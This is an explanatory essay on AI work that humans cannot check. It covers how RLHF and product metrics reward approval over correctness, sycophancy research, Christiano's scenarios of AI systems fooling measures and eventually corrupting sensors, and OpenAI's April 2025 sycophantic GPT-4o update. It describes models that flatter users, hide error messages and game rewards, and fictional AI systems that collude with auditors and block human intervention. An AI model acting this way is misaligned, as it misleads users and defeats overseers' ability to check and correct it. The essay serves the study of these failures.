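# AI work that humans cannot check but that users and product metrics count as success

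## Correctness, approval and what product metrics record

AI systems now write software, research summaries, legal drafts and personal advice. In most of these uses, a person looks over the result before acting on it but often cannot tell whether it is right. A manager who does not program accepts a program because it runs, and a patient accepts an explanation because it is clear. *Hard-to-check work* is output that the people approving it cannot reliably judge with the time and knowledge they have.

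Unnoticed mistakes are an old problem in every profession, but AI systems add a feedback loop. Companies train these systems partly on people's judgements of their output and choose which version to release partly by how users respond, so they partly optimise for any consistent error in people's judgement. A system could then get better at producing work that looks right without being correct more often. User satisfaction and user numbers would rise, and nobody would report the errors because nobody would have noticed them.

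For example, suppose an AI system writes a small program that calculates sales tax for an online shop. The program is *correct* if careful experts with no time limit, or later events such as a tax audit, would show that it does what the shop owner wanted. It has the owner's *approval* if the owner accepts it or rates it well, perhaps after trying three orders. If an AI company was training the system on tasks like this one, the program also received a *training score*, a number that a computer assigned as an easily obtained substitute for a person's approval. Correctness, approval and training score can disagree in any combination. A program that mishandles tax-exempt customers may get the owner's approval and a high score, and a correct program with an ugly printout may get neither.

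### How approval enters training

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, starts out as a predictor of text. Of the methods developers use to turn it into an assistant, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) depends most on approval. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' instructions. They then collect people's preferences between alternative responses and use them to train a *reward model*, which predicts which response people will prefer. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses score highly with the reward model. This last step involves scoring enormous numbers of responses, and live human ratings would be too expensive at that scale, according to *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement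 Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

The mathematics is short. For a prompt x, write y₁ for the response that a person chose and y₂ for the one that the person turned down. The reward model gives each response a number r, and developers adjust the model to make this quantity small:

−log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The quantity shrinks as the chosen response's score rises relative to the other's. The formula does not include correctness. Lambert likewise notes that the chosen answer is often not correct, only better than the alternative shown, and that both may be wrong.

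In the last step developers maximise the average score minus a penalty for moving far from the starting model. A number β sets the weight of the penalty. Lambert derives the best solution to this problem, in which the trained model gives response y with a probability proportional to

p₀(y | x) · e^( r(x, y) / β )

where p₀ is the probability under the starting model. Suppose that the starting model gives a correct answer and a wrong but persuasive one equally often, and that raters' tastes have led the reward model to score the wrong one higher by 1. With β at 0.5, the ideal trained model gives the wrong answer e² times as often as the correct one, or about 7.4 times. With a weaker penalty, β at 0.25, the ratio is about 55. (The numbers are invented. The exponential is not.) Real training only approximates this solution, but it pushes in the same direction.

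Sometimes the problem is that the reward model predicts people's ratings badly. A chart in the *Wasserstein* paper, adapted from earlier work by Gao and colleagues, shows how two scores change as training moves a model further from its starting point. The score from the reward model used in training keeps rising. The score from a "gold" reward model, which stands in for the real target, rises at first and then falls. Engineers call this over-optimisation, and the penalty weighted by β is one defence against it.

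A perfect reward model would prevent over-optimisation but still reproduce people's mistakes along with their good judgement. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2024) examines one such mistake, *sycophancy*, which is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. The team took 15,000 pairs of responses from a human preference data set published by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair on 23 features, and the team estimated which features predicted the human choice. Matching the user's views was among the strongest predictors. In a separate test, people and reward models chose between well-written responses that confirmed a user's false belief and responses that corrected it. They tended to prefer the truthful ones, but not reliably. When the team optimised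 responses harder against the reward model for Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased while others decreased. In these data, approval usually favoured accuracy but was biased towards agreement. The models date from 2023, so the size of the bias may well differ today.

Training scores can also come from automatic checks, such as whether a mathematics answer matches the known one or whether code passes its tests. Lambert lists this method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, as the newest of the three main methods for turning a text predictor into an assistant. A system can still pass an incomplete test without doing the job, which is a form of *reward hacking* (scoring well on a measure without doing what its designers meant it to capture). But the score does not depend on anyone's impression of the work. People's approval therefore matters most in training for work that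 no automatic check covers, such as advice, explanation and research judgement.

### How approval enters the choice of model

Approval also matters when a company decides what to release, in the form of *product metrics*, figures the company tracks on the use of its product. The thumbs-up rate comes from users who click to rate a response. The return rate is the share of users who come back within some period, such as a week. For coding assistants, a company may count how many proposed changes programmers accept. The company compares two versions by running an *A/B test*, in which it gives each version to a different group of users and looks at the difference in the metrics.

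In OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company behind ChatGPT described its own sequence of checks at the time. Staff ran a candidate model on fixed sets of test questions, a procedure they regarded as "a proxy for how useful our model is for our users". Experienced employees spent time talking to it, and other tests covered safety. If the candidate still looked promising, the company ran an A/B test on a small number of users and compared thumbs ratings, preferences between side-by-side responses, and usage patterns. (OpenAI had also fed thumbs data into training, so one kind of click could influence both stages.)

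These figures track correctness fairly well where users run into the errors. Someone who gets the wrong opening hours for a restaurant and finds the door locked will click thumbs-down or stop asking. Someone who gets bad advice on investing a pension will only find out in twenty years, and until then will return to the product as often as someone who got good advice. Lambert also warns about signals that companies infer from behaviour, such as time spent on a page, closing a tab or repeating a question, when nobody has examined how the measure interacts with the setting it comes from. A user may repeat a question because the first answer was bad or because it was interesting.

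An A/B test puts much less pressure on a model's behaviour than training does. It yields one decision per candidate, whether to release it, whereas training uses scores for a vast number of individual responses. But that decision applies to the whole candidate, including changes in behaviour that nobody intended or measured.

### An invented example with 1,000 outputs

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 pieces of work, 600 of them correct, and human reviewers accept or reject each one. After an update, the system again gets 600 out of 1,000 right. Reviewers still accept 90% of correct outputs, but the share of wrong outputs they accept, their *false positive rate*, rises from 40% to 65% because the new version's mistakes are harder to spot.

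| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs | 600 | 600 |
| Correct outputs accepted | 540 | 540 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 160 | 260 |
| Wrong outputs caught | 240 | 140 |
| Approval (all accepted outputs) | 700 (70%) | 800 (80%) |
| Share of accepted outputs that are wrong | 23% | 32.5% |

The company can see that approval has risen by ten percentage points and that reviewers have found 100 fewer errors, and both changes look like progress. Its records don't include the number of correct outputs or accepted errors, because a reviewer who could tell which outputs were wrong would have rejected them.

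Write c for the share of outputs that are correct, t for the share of correct outputs that reviewers accept, and f for the false positive rate. Then

approval = c·t + (1 − c)·f

The approval rate depends on three numbers the company doesn't know: c, t and f. If the company assumes that its reviewers are as sharp as before (t = 0.9, f = 0.4), it will solve for c and conclude that 800 outputs in 1,000 are now correct. Reviewers would also accept 800 outputs and reject 200 if that were true, as in the table. Approval could even rise while the work got worse. With f at 0.65, approval would stay above its old 70% until the number of correct outputs fell from 600 to 200.

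Rechecking work that people have already accepted would show which of the two worlds a company is in. Careful experts who rechecked 100 accepted outputs at random would expect to find about 32 wrong ones in the world of the table and 10 in the happier one. But for hard-to-check work, the company is short of such experts' time, and it has little reason to pay for more when all its figures are improving.

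The jump from 40% to 65% in the example is made up, so the example partly assumes its conclusion. Experiments have measured rises in the false positive rate of real judges, but the findings are disputed. In practice, updates usually improve correctness too, and approval then overstates a real gain.

### Errors that leave no record

Some of the 260 accepted errors will surface later, when a customer complains or a bridge calculation fails inspection and someone traces the fault back. An error stays out of the record when nobody recognises it, when the harm comes late or is spread thinly over many people, or when there is no single event to report. Legal definitions of an AI incident can be used to test how many of these errors an official reporting system would record.

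Point 49 of *Article 3* in the European Commission's online edition of the European Union's 2024 AI Act defines a "serious incident" as "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of Union law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

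The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which concerns the duty to report serious incidents, counts misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy as possible incidents or malfunctions. One of its examples of indirect harm is a system that misreads a medical image and so leads a physician to the wrong diagnosis. But a provider must report within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident, or sooner for deaths and infrastructure failures, so an error that nobody recognises never triggers this deadline. There must also be at least a likely causal link, and the test is whether the harm would have occurred without the malfunction. A hospital can often answer that for a wrong diagnosis, but probably nobody can for a business strategy that an AI system drafted and three managers revised.

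The reporting duty is also a poor fit for small harms spread across many people, such as tax advice that costs 100,000 people 50 euros each. The Commission's draft treats damage to property as serious when it makes the property unusable for its purpose and exceeds 5% of the purchase price, a test that hardly fits a small overpayment. A footnote does allow for the scale and monetary value of harm, so a regulator might add the losses up. The Act also has a category for collective harm, "widespread infringement", but it covers only acts contrary to Union law, and the Commission reads the reporting duty as applying only when the infringement is also a serious incident.

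The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines AI incidents more broadly. Its *Name it to tame it* describes an AI incident as "an event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of AI systems leads to harm, including harm to communities and to labour and intellectual property rights. A slow decline in the quality of advice could count as a circumstance, with no single event needed. Someone still has to notice the harm, because the OECD's monitor of AI incidents draws on public sources, which don't include errors that no one has recognised.

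The European duty under Article 73 applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has postponed the rules for those systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but left the definition of a serious incident unchanged. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents. Legislators reasonably wrote these rules for accidents and violations of rights rather than for mediocre research memos, so a short list of reported incidents is weak evidence about how many wrong outputs people have accepted.

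### Hard for whom, and for how long

Anyone with a few hours to spare could check much of the work that seems hard to check. For example, a contract's clause 4 may contradict its clause 31, which any patient reader would find. But people often miss errors even when they have the information to catch them. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, cites flight-simulator studies of professional pilots working with an automated system that was sometimes wrong. The pilots had an error rate of around 55% in situations where the information in front of them would have exposed the system's mistake.

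Other work can be checked only by experts, and AI models have improved quickly at it. GPQA is a test of doctoral-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology. By the same article's figures, experts with doctorates answer about 65% correctly, the best version of GPT-4 scored 39% when the test came out in late 2023, and the leading model in 2026 scores about 94%. The article concedes that the comparison is rough. Still, it means that when an expert and the model disagree on such a question, the expert is more often wrong. An expert's rejection of an answer is therefore weaker evidence that the answer is wrong than it used to be.

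Finally, some work is impossible to check, however much time people have. Clear examples are rarer than one might expect because many questions are settled by later events. But later events will not show what would have happened to a firm under a strategy it rejected.

How hard a piece of work is to check can change. A new tool may let a computer verify work that once took a specialist a month to check. Work can also become harder to check if reviewers lose the skill. The World Economic Forum article gives the hypothetical example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them, and who may eventually stop noticing a strategic omission. The article includes no measurements of this loss of skill.

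To compute a false positive rate, an experimenter has to know which outputs are wrong, so every such experiment uses tasks with answers that somebody has already established. These experiments can therefore directly measure only how judges behave when they lack time or expertise. Any claim about work that no human can judge is an extrapolation from those results. The extrapolation may be reasonable, since judges with less to go on should be easier to mislead, but it needs its own argument.

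### No intent to deceive is needed

The drift towards approval can produce convincing errors that look like lies without any *scheming*, the term researchers use for a model covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. In the formula for the trained model, a wrong answer becomes more frequent because its score is higher, even if the model has no representation of the rater or of the answer's wrongness. In an A/B test, the company makes the selection, not the model. Given two equally correct candidates, the company picks the one whose errors reviewers miss, because that one has the better figures.

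*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) gives a mathematical version of this point. It models human raters who see only part of what an AI system does, as when an assistant runs commands in the background and the user sees a summary. If raters assume that things went well whenever no error message appears, RLHF rewards the system for hiding error messages. In a second case, it rewards cluttering the output with overly long logs. These theorems about idealised raters establish that the incentive exists, but not how often real training produces the behaviour.

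An investigator who searches a drifting model for a secret plan may find none and wrongly conclude that nothing is wrong with it. The model's own report that its work is sound may come from the same training rather than from an intent to deceive. Approval figures cannot distinguish a drifting model from a scheming one, since a scheming model would also try to get its work accepted. The pattern of errors might, because a drifting model's mistakes should be concentrated where raters are weak, whatever the subject, while a scheming model's should favour a particular goal.

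## Paul Christiano's 2019 scenario of measures that improve while control is lost

The company in the invented example let through 100 extra errors and saw its figures improve. In March 2019 Paul Christiano, a researcher then at OpenAI who had helped to develop RLHF, described in *What failure looks like* what might follow if whole economies and governments worked that way. In the first part, companies, police forces and legislatures use machine learning to improve the figures they track. The figures improve, but people slowly lose their say over where society is heading. This can happen without AI systems that seek influence for themselves. The second part covers such systems, whose behavior is close to scheming.

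### The argument in four premises

Christiano wrote the scenario as a narrative. As an argument, it has four premises.

1. Trial and error is a powerful way to reach any goal that people can easily measure over a short time, and a poor way to reach other goals.
2. What people can easily measure differs from what they want.
3. Machine learning makes trial and error much stronger, which widens the gap between the measured result and the wanted one.
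4. As the gap widens, people lose the ability to notice and correct it.

If all four hold, optimisation for easily measured goals will eventually steer society in place of human intentions.

Christiano illustrates the first premise with a voter called Bob. A campaign can try many messages on Bob and keep the ones that move him to vote for Alice. This trial and error can't show whether voting for Alice would help create the society Bob wants, because no result comes back after each attempt. The premise leaves out the possibility that a system could learn to reason on tasks with quick results and apply that skill to tasks without them, as a doctor trained on past cases does with a new patient. The argument only works if this transfer is too weak to close the gap between the two kinds of task.

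For the second premise Christiano gives five pairs, paraphrased here:

| Easy to measure | What people want |
|---|---|
| Whether an argument persuaded someone | Whether it helped that person find out what is true |
| How uncertain someone feels | How much that person knows |
| Reported satisfaction with life | A good life |
| Reported crimes | Fewer actual crimes |
| Wealth on paper | Control over real resources |

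The third premise has a weak and a strong version. In the weak one, the measures and the goals they stand for both improve, but the measures improve faster. In the strong one, the measures improve while the goals suffer. Christiano's examples are of the strong kind. Corporations come to profit mostly by manipulating consumers and capturing regulators, and police forces make citizens feel safe by hiding failures and suppressing complaints. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes the general pattern, in which people use a metric to improve a system until further optimisation is useless or harmful.

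Relative cost could explain the switch from real improvement to appearance, which the strong version has to account for. Suppose a police chief can raise the public's reported sense of security by one point with either $1 million of extra patrols or $3 million of public relations. The chief pays for patrols. Once the most useful patrols are on the street, the next point may cost $5 million in patrols, which makes public relations cheaper. AI could reduce the cost of either, so the strong version depends on which one gets cheaper faster.

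Police officers respond to measures like this without any machine learning. Canice Prendergast's *Drive and Wave* examines the Los Angeles police, whose formal oversight tightened in 1998, after a scandal in the force's Rampart division, and eased in late 2002. According to the online magazine ProMarket, the 1998 reform used public complaints to investigate officers. Officers began driving past trouble and waving, which gave few people cause to complain. The ratio of arrests to crimes fell by 40% and recovered after 2002. The Los Angeles Sheriff's Department, which polices neighbouring areas, had no such dip, so a regional trend is an unlikely explanation. ProMarket adds that homicides rose after the first reform. The episode supports the second premise but not the fourth, because the problem was visible in separate records of arrests and homicides. It doesn't settle the third premise, that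 machine learning would widen the gap.

Sometimes no separate record exists. Theory predicts that police forces under pressure to meet targets will doctor their crime figures, but researchers see only the doctored figures. Laurel Eckhouse found a way round this in a study of American policing. Departments can reclassify a reported rape as "unfounded", meaning that no crime took place, but they cannot do this with other violent crimes. That difference gives researchers a possible sign of manipulation, for which they would otherwise have little evidence.

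Christiano accepts that people will for a while recognise bad measures and replace them. But he expects this work to become too complex for human reasoning, so people will hand it over to trial and error as well, which will again optimise for something easy to measure. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people really will be getting richer for a while.

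Ben Pace's widely read summary, *What Failure Looks Like: Distilling the Discussion*, is bleaker than Christiano's original. In it, economic output and life satisfaction look excellent on paper while people's lives are miserable. Pace warns that he probably made most of his mistakes where he added concrete detail, and this looks like one of them, because miserable people know they are miserable and tell each other. Christiano's own version is harder to detect because many of the gains are real and the loss is in people's ability to choose a different course.

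### Repairing each failure with a better measure

People do fix bad measures, so the fourth premise needs the most defence. Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) is a piece of fiction in which people fix every bad measure they find. ("Outer alignment" is the problem of training a system on the goal that people actually want.)

In the story, AI systems run factories, invest money and design weapons. At first, people can follow the plans. Later they cannot tell why one factory design is better than another, so they judge by results: the products sell, account balances rise and cities survive in war games. Some of these results turn out to be false. An AI adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report an excellent quarter that does not correspond to any revenue. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city, but the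 city looks fine from outside because the enemy has corrupted the city's communications.

People repair each failure. They penalise the adviser whenever a fraud comes to light, even long afterwards, replace false audit figures with corrected ones, and watch the city by satellite. The systems stop optimising for this quarter's figure and learn to treat it as an early sign of what people will conclude next year. This is an improvement because most fraud no longer benefits the systems.

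But training now favours whatever prevents reports of trouble. Preventing reports is nearly the same as preventing trouble, as long as people can recognise trouble when they look for it. Every repair in the scenario starts when a person notices something, and a failure that nobody notices brings no penalty. Meanwhile, AI systems build the sensors, keep the accounts and audit the auditors.

People in the story also train AI watchdogs to explain dangers to them, and the early warnings lead to real reforms. Later, people can no longer tell sound warnings from baseless ones, because a system trained to find alarming stories will always find some. Auditors trained to be sceptical always report a problem but can never demonstrate it in terms a person could follow. In the end the machines corrupt or destroy the sensors and stop anyone who tries to intervene.

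That ending goes far beyond unnoticed errors in memos and code, and Christiano did not offer it as his forecast. He wrote that the story assumes a harder technical problem and a more competent society than he expected, and that it ends worse than he expected. He also found it plausible that things would become a mess much earlier, with AI systems openly committing fraud. That would also be bad, but incident reports would record the fraud.

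### Institutions that stop needing people

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose influence even if every measure were accurate. They start from the premise that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. People also control institutions deliberately, through voting and consumer choice, but much of the pressure on institutions is a by-product of this dependence. The paper argues that as AI systems replace human labour and judgement, that pressure disappears, and voting and consumer choice weaken too. The effects also spread between domains, since economic power shapes politics and culture, which in turn shape the economy.

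For example, a tax office might replace 10,000 clerks with an AI system. Returns then take a day instead of a month, errors fall, and independent auditors confirm both figures. But the clerks could have gone on strike, leaked a document to a newspaper or refused an unlawful order. The office never tracked those possibilities, so its figures are accurate but don't show that they were lost.

Better checking would help in Christiano's scenario, where people approve things they would reject if they understood them. But the minister who approved the tax system may have judged every part of it correctly, so that case may need a different remedy.

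The weak point in the argument by Kulveit and colleagues is how much it attributes to dependence on labour. Pensioners do little paid work, yet democracies spend heavily on them. A defender could reply that pensioners live in states that need everyone else's work. States with large oil revenues are the closest test, since they depend less on their citizens' taxes, but they include both Norway and Saudi Arabia. The contrast between them suggests that institutions built before the money arrived matter a great deal.

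### Buyers, shocks, time and better instruments

Buyers normally drop products that do not work, but Christiano said in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP that people would eventually be unable to roll back a system run by AI, because they would have no other options and the system could stop them. He said almost all of the "people" (his quotation marks) doing anything in the world would oppose rolling it back.

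This reply applies only to the end of the process. In the early years buyers can and do leave, but they leave over failures they can see. If two firms sell advice that looks equally good, and one spends more on making it correct, that firm has higher costs but attracts no more buyers. Competition therefore improves the qualities buyers can see and erodes the others. Reputation, warranties and liability counteract this, but each works only if someone eventually finds the error.

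A financial shock can expose a fraud that customers have missed. Bernard Madoff sent his clients statements of steady gains for many years, until the financial crisis of 2008 led them to ask for more money than he had. His fraud was an instance of Christiano's fifth pair. In the 2021 story, however, if people penalise every fraud that a shock exposes, the remaining frauds will be those that survive shocks. Christiano also suggests in *What failure looks like* that people who are good at stopping small failures may see no medium-sized ones before a large one. If so, we would expect a lack of warnings in both a safe world and a dangerous one, so that lack can't count as evidence for the scenario.

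A slow failure should also leave time to adapt, and Christiano largely agrees. He called his 2021 story significantly less scary if progress is slow, and in his 2019 comments on *What failure looks like* he wrote that his median outcome was that people solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. But he worries that time helps only while people still understand enough to use it. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he described the most likely risk as a world in which very few humans understand the most important domains.

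The most serious objection is probably that better AI would help solve the problem. Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, argued in the comments on the 2019 post that Christiano's middle stage is unstable. People with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and to undo damage such as the manipulation of users for clicks. If they had already lost the power to do that, he expected them to lose nearly all control. AI can also improve measurement directly. A system could interview 50,000 citizens in depth about their lives, instead of asking for a number from one to ten as surveys do now.

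Earlier in the same exchange, Christiano himself wrote that most ways of corrupting sensors would involve early hints that a weaker AI could spot, though he expected this defence to fail eventually. One reply to the objection is that someone still has to judge the AI that does the repairing and measuring, and the watchdogs in his story have the same problem. How well people can judge it depends on whether checking work is easier than producing it.

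### How soon errors come to light

The objections about buyers and shocks both depend on events revealing errors while people can still act on them. How soon events reveal errors varies greatly, even within one kind of work.

| Work | Errors that show soon | Errors that show late or never |
|---|---|---|
| Code | A crash or an obviously wrong result, within minutes or days | A security hole, until somebody finds it |
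| Medicine | A treatment that fails in an acute illness, within hours or weeks | A preventive drug that prevents nothing, after years of trials |
| Investment | A missed payment or a sharp loss, within days or months | An adviser's lack of skill, after decades |
| Policy | A shortage or a queue, within weeks | Effects on crime or schooling, after years and often in dispute |
| Research | A result that other laboratories cannot reproduce, within months if they try | A field's pursuit of the wrong question, after decades or never |

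Code has the fastest feedback, but only for faults that normal use triggers. The Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, was in released code for about two years before researchers found it in 2014.

Medical progress can be slow even when doctors measure something every day. Doctors used to give certain drugs to heart attack survivors to suppress irregular heartbeats, and the drugs did suppress them. In 1989 the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial found that patients on two of these drugs died more often than patients on a placebo. Doctors could not have learned this without a controlled trial, because some of their patients would have died anyway. AI may speed up the design and analysis of trials, but a five-year study still has to follow its patients for five years.

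An investment adviser's skill can take a century to distinguish from luck. Suppose an adviser beats the market by 2 percentage points a year on average, and the yearly results have a standard deviation of 10 points. After T years, the uncertainty in the average (its standard error) is 10/√T points. The adviser's true edge is twice that uncertainty, a common threshold for telling the two apart, only after 100 years. Clients will have judged the adviser on manner and recent luck long before then.

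Policy is also hard to evaluate because there is no copy of the country that went without the policy to compare it with. Prendergast could identify the effect of the Los Angeles reforms because the neighboring sheriff's department did not adopt them and because they were later reversed. Research varies most, since a wrong measurement may fail the next time someone uses it, while a mediocre research agenda can produce publications for an entire career.

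So buyers and events are a good defence against AI-written code that crashes, but a poor one against bad AI-written pension advice. The argument is strongest for work in the right-hand column, and it would become more worrying if AI systems took over that work as quickly as the rest.

### Which premises experiments can test

The first premise is close to a truism, apart from the question of transfer. Experimenters can test transfer by training a system on tasks with quick, reliable results, then examining it on tasks it was not trained on but whose answers experts know. To test the second premise, experts can recheck approved work, as in the invented example. They need to do this separately for each kind of work, because a large gap in medical advice implies nothing about the gap in spreadsheets.

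If the third premise holds, more training on approval should raise the false positive rate of the people who judge the output. In the weak version, correctness still improves, but less than approval does, and in the strong version it falls.

Experiments can settle only part of the fourth premise. They can measure whether reviewers get worse as they depend on AI and whether AI assistance helps them catch more errors, but not whether a society that has handed over its factories, audits and police could still change its mind. The claim that it could not is still a forecast, and it depends heavily on the third premise. If judges were no easier to mislead after a system had trained on their approval, there would have to be some other reason to expect the gap to grow faster than people could close it.

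## The ChatGPT update of April 2025 that tested well and flattered users

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, with a version that test users had preferred to the alternatives. Three days after completing the release, the company began to withdraw it because it was absurdly flattering. OpenAI published a long account of its mistakes on 2 May. In November the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reconstructed events inside the company from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of whom spoke anonymously.

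### What changed in training

OpenAI had made several major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each one, engineers tested many small training changes separately and merged the promising ones into a single model. According to OpenAI, the April changes concerned user feedback, fresher data and memory (what ChatGPT retains about each user), among other things. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

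One of the April changes added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI trains its models on several such signals at once, which reward qualities such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The company believed that the April changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data had probably made the sycophancy worse.

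In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) infers that OpenAI trained a separate reward model to predict users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this model was too easy to over-optimise. He also quotes OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, who suspects that sycophancy arises when the person who writes a prompt also rates the answer. Thumbs data always has this flaw. For example, a user who asks whether a business plan is any good usually wrote the plan, and then rates the reply.

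An invented example shows how changes that look harmless one at a time can add up. Suppose a user submits a weak business plan, and the starting model would praise it or criticise it equally often. The combined reward favours honest criticism by 0.6 points, and each of three training changes takes 0.25 points off that lead. The formula for the ideal trained model given earlier, with β at 0.1, then yields these shares:

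| Training changes included | Lead of the honest answer | Share of answers that flatter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.2% |
| One | 0.35 | 3% |
| Two | 0.10 | 27% |
| All three | −0.15 | 82% |

An engineer who tests any one change alone will see honest criticism 97% of the time. Flattery dominates only in the merged model, so somebody has to test that model for it. The example assumes that the effects add together, and OpenAI has not published the real weights.

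### What each check measured

The engineers produced many versions of the April update. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company kept the few that scored highest on intelligence and safety and gave them to some users in an A/B test. One version, which staff came to call HH, stood out.

The fixed sets of test questions covered subjects such as mathematics, coding and chat. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases tracked sycophancy. Fortune pointed out that week that the company's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, prohibited flattering users. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. A sycophancy test was feasible at the time, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022, according to the Times.

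OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly looked for harm by malicious users, not flattery of ordinary ones. OpenAI also tested its models for deception and hallucination (stating false things as fact), but it used those results mainly to track progress, so a bad score would not necessarily have stopped a release.

Four employees told the Times that users in the A/B test preferred HH's responses and were more likely to come back daily. The company could not tell from these results whether a user had received good advice or a compliment. The model had also been trained on thumbs data, so a good thumbs rating was weak evidence that it had improved in any other way. In terms of the earlier formula, approval had gone up, but the company could not tell whether c or f had changed.

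According to OpenAI, some of the expert testers who talked to the model before launch said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but their testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the Times that the team had found HH off, too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user. Three employees said that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

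The remedy depends on which account is right. If the testers felt only a vague unease, a proper sycophancy test would have given managers a number they could act on. If the testers had already named the problem, the check worked and managers overruled it, so the company mainly needed a rule about when testers' judgement can stop a launch. The employees' version relies on a few people, most of them unnamed, and comes from a team with an interest in having been right. But OpenAI also concedes that there was a warning and that it launched anyway because the users who had tried the model liked it.

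Lambert finds the decision easy to understand. He estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before a release, and almost all were positive. Researchers learn to trust a measurement over a hunch, and a long list of measurements can look complete when it isn't. He also says the new model may have been a better assistant for most purposes and failed only at personal reflection and debate.

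### Release and rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced on X that it had improved ChatGPT's intelligence and personality. The most vocal users complained at once. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. In *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, Goldman (2025) described asking for feedback on an outline and reading that her material was "amazing" and "a game-changer". She enjoyed the praise until she began to wonder whether ChatGPT would ever tell her that an idea was second-rate.

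By Sunday OpenAI had decided the model was not acceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about a day. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It added that no single default personality could suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week.

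Users probably noticed within a weekend the flattery that the A/B test had missed because they could compare the replies they got. A test user whose essay was praised in a private conversation had no reason to doubt the praise. On social media, people saw the same praise going to everyone, including the owner of the imaginary cafe. The joke questions were also a crude experiment, since the person asking already knew the right answer. Flattery about work the user could not judge, such as a tax plan or a proof, would have been much harder to expose this way.

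The averages in the A/B test may also have been accurate. Most users could have liked HH while a minority disliked it intensely, and complaints from a minority hardly move an average. In that case the public complaints and the test results were both right, but neither measures how often HH was wrong.

### The version that came back

OpenAI replaced HH with a version from late March that staff called GG, which became the default again for hundreds of millions of users. The company described GG's responses as more balanced, which they were compared with HH's. But Altman had written on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify GG as one of them. They report that OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

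HH's conspicuous fault lasted a few days, and GG's milder one lasted much longer. GG had been in use for about a month before HH without a public outcry on a similar scale. Afterwards GG's fault was publicly known because the chief executive had described it, but it was mild enough for the company to accept in exchange for better mathematics and code. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a change to the system prompt of the model that stayed in production, and acknowledges that such prompts have less effect than further training. GPT-4o remained the default until GPT-5 replaced it in August 2025.

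Few people affected by a mild fault complain about it. In March, Altman and other leaders had received a series of puzzling emails from users who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. The users described these conversations as wonderful, so the conversations would have counted as successes in a satisfaction survey. Altman asked his staff to look into the emails, but the company's investigators were searching conversations for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, and did not yet look for signs of psychological distress.

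Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025. Nine were hospitalized and three died. By November, OpenAI faced five wrongful death lawsuits. These cases cannot establish how much harm GG did, because some of the conversations began before its release, and among hundreds of millions of users, many would have had a crisis with any chatbot or without one. After releasing GPT-5, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Without a comparison group, this estimate can't show how much harm GG did either, but OpenAI could have produced a similar one months earlier.

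### What OpenAI promised

In its post of 2 May, OpenAI said it would treat behaviour issues, including hallucination, deception, reliability and personality, as possible reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on qualitative signals "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models before launch, and announce even subtle changes, along with their known limitations. OpenAI had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle.

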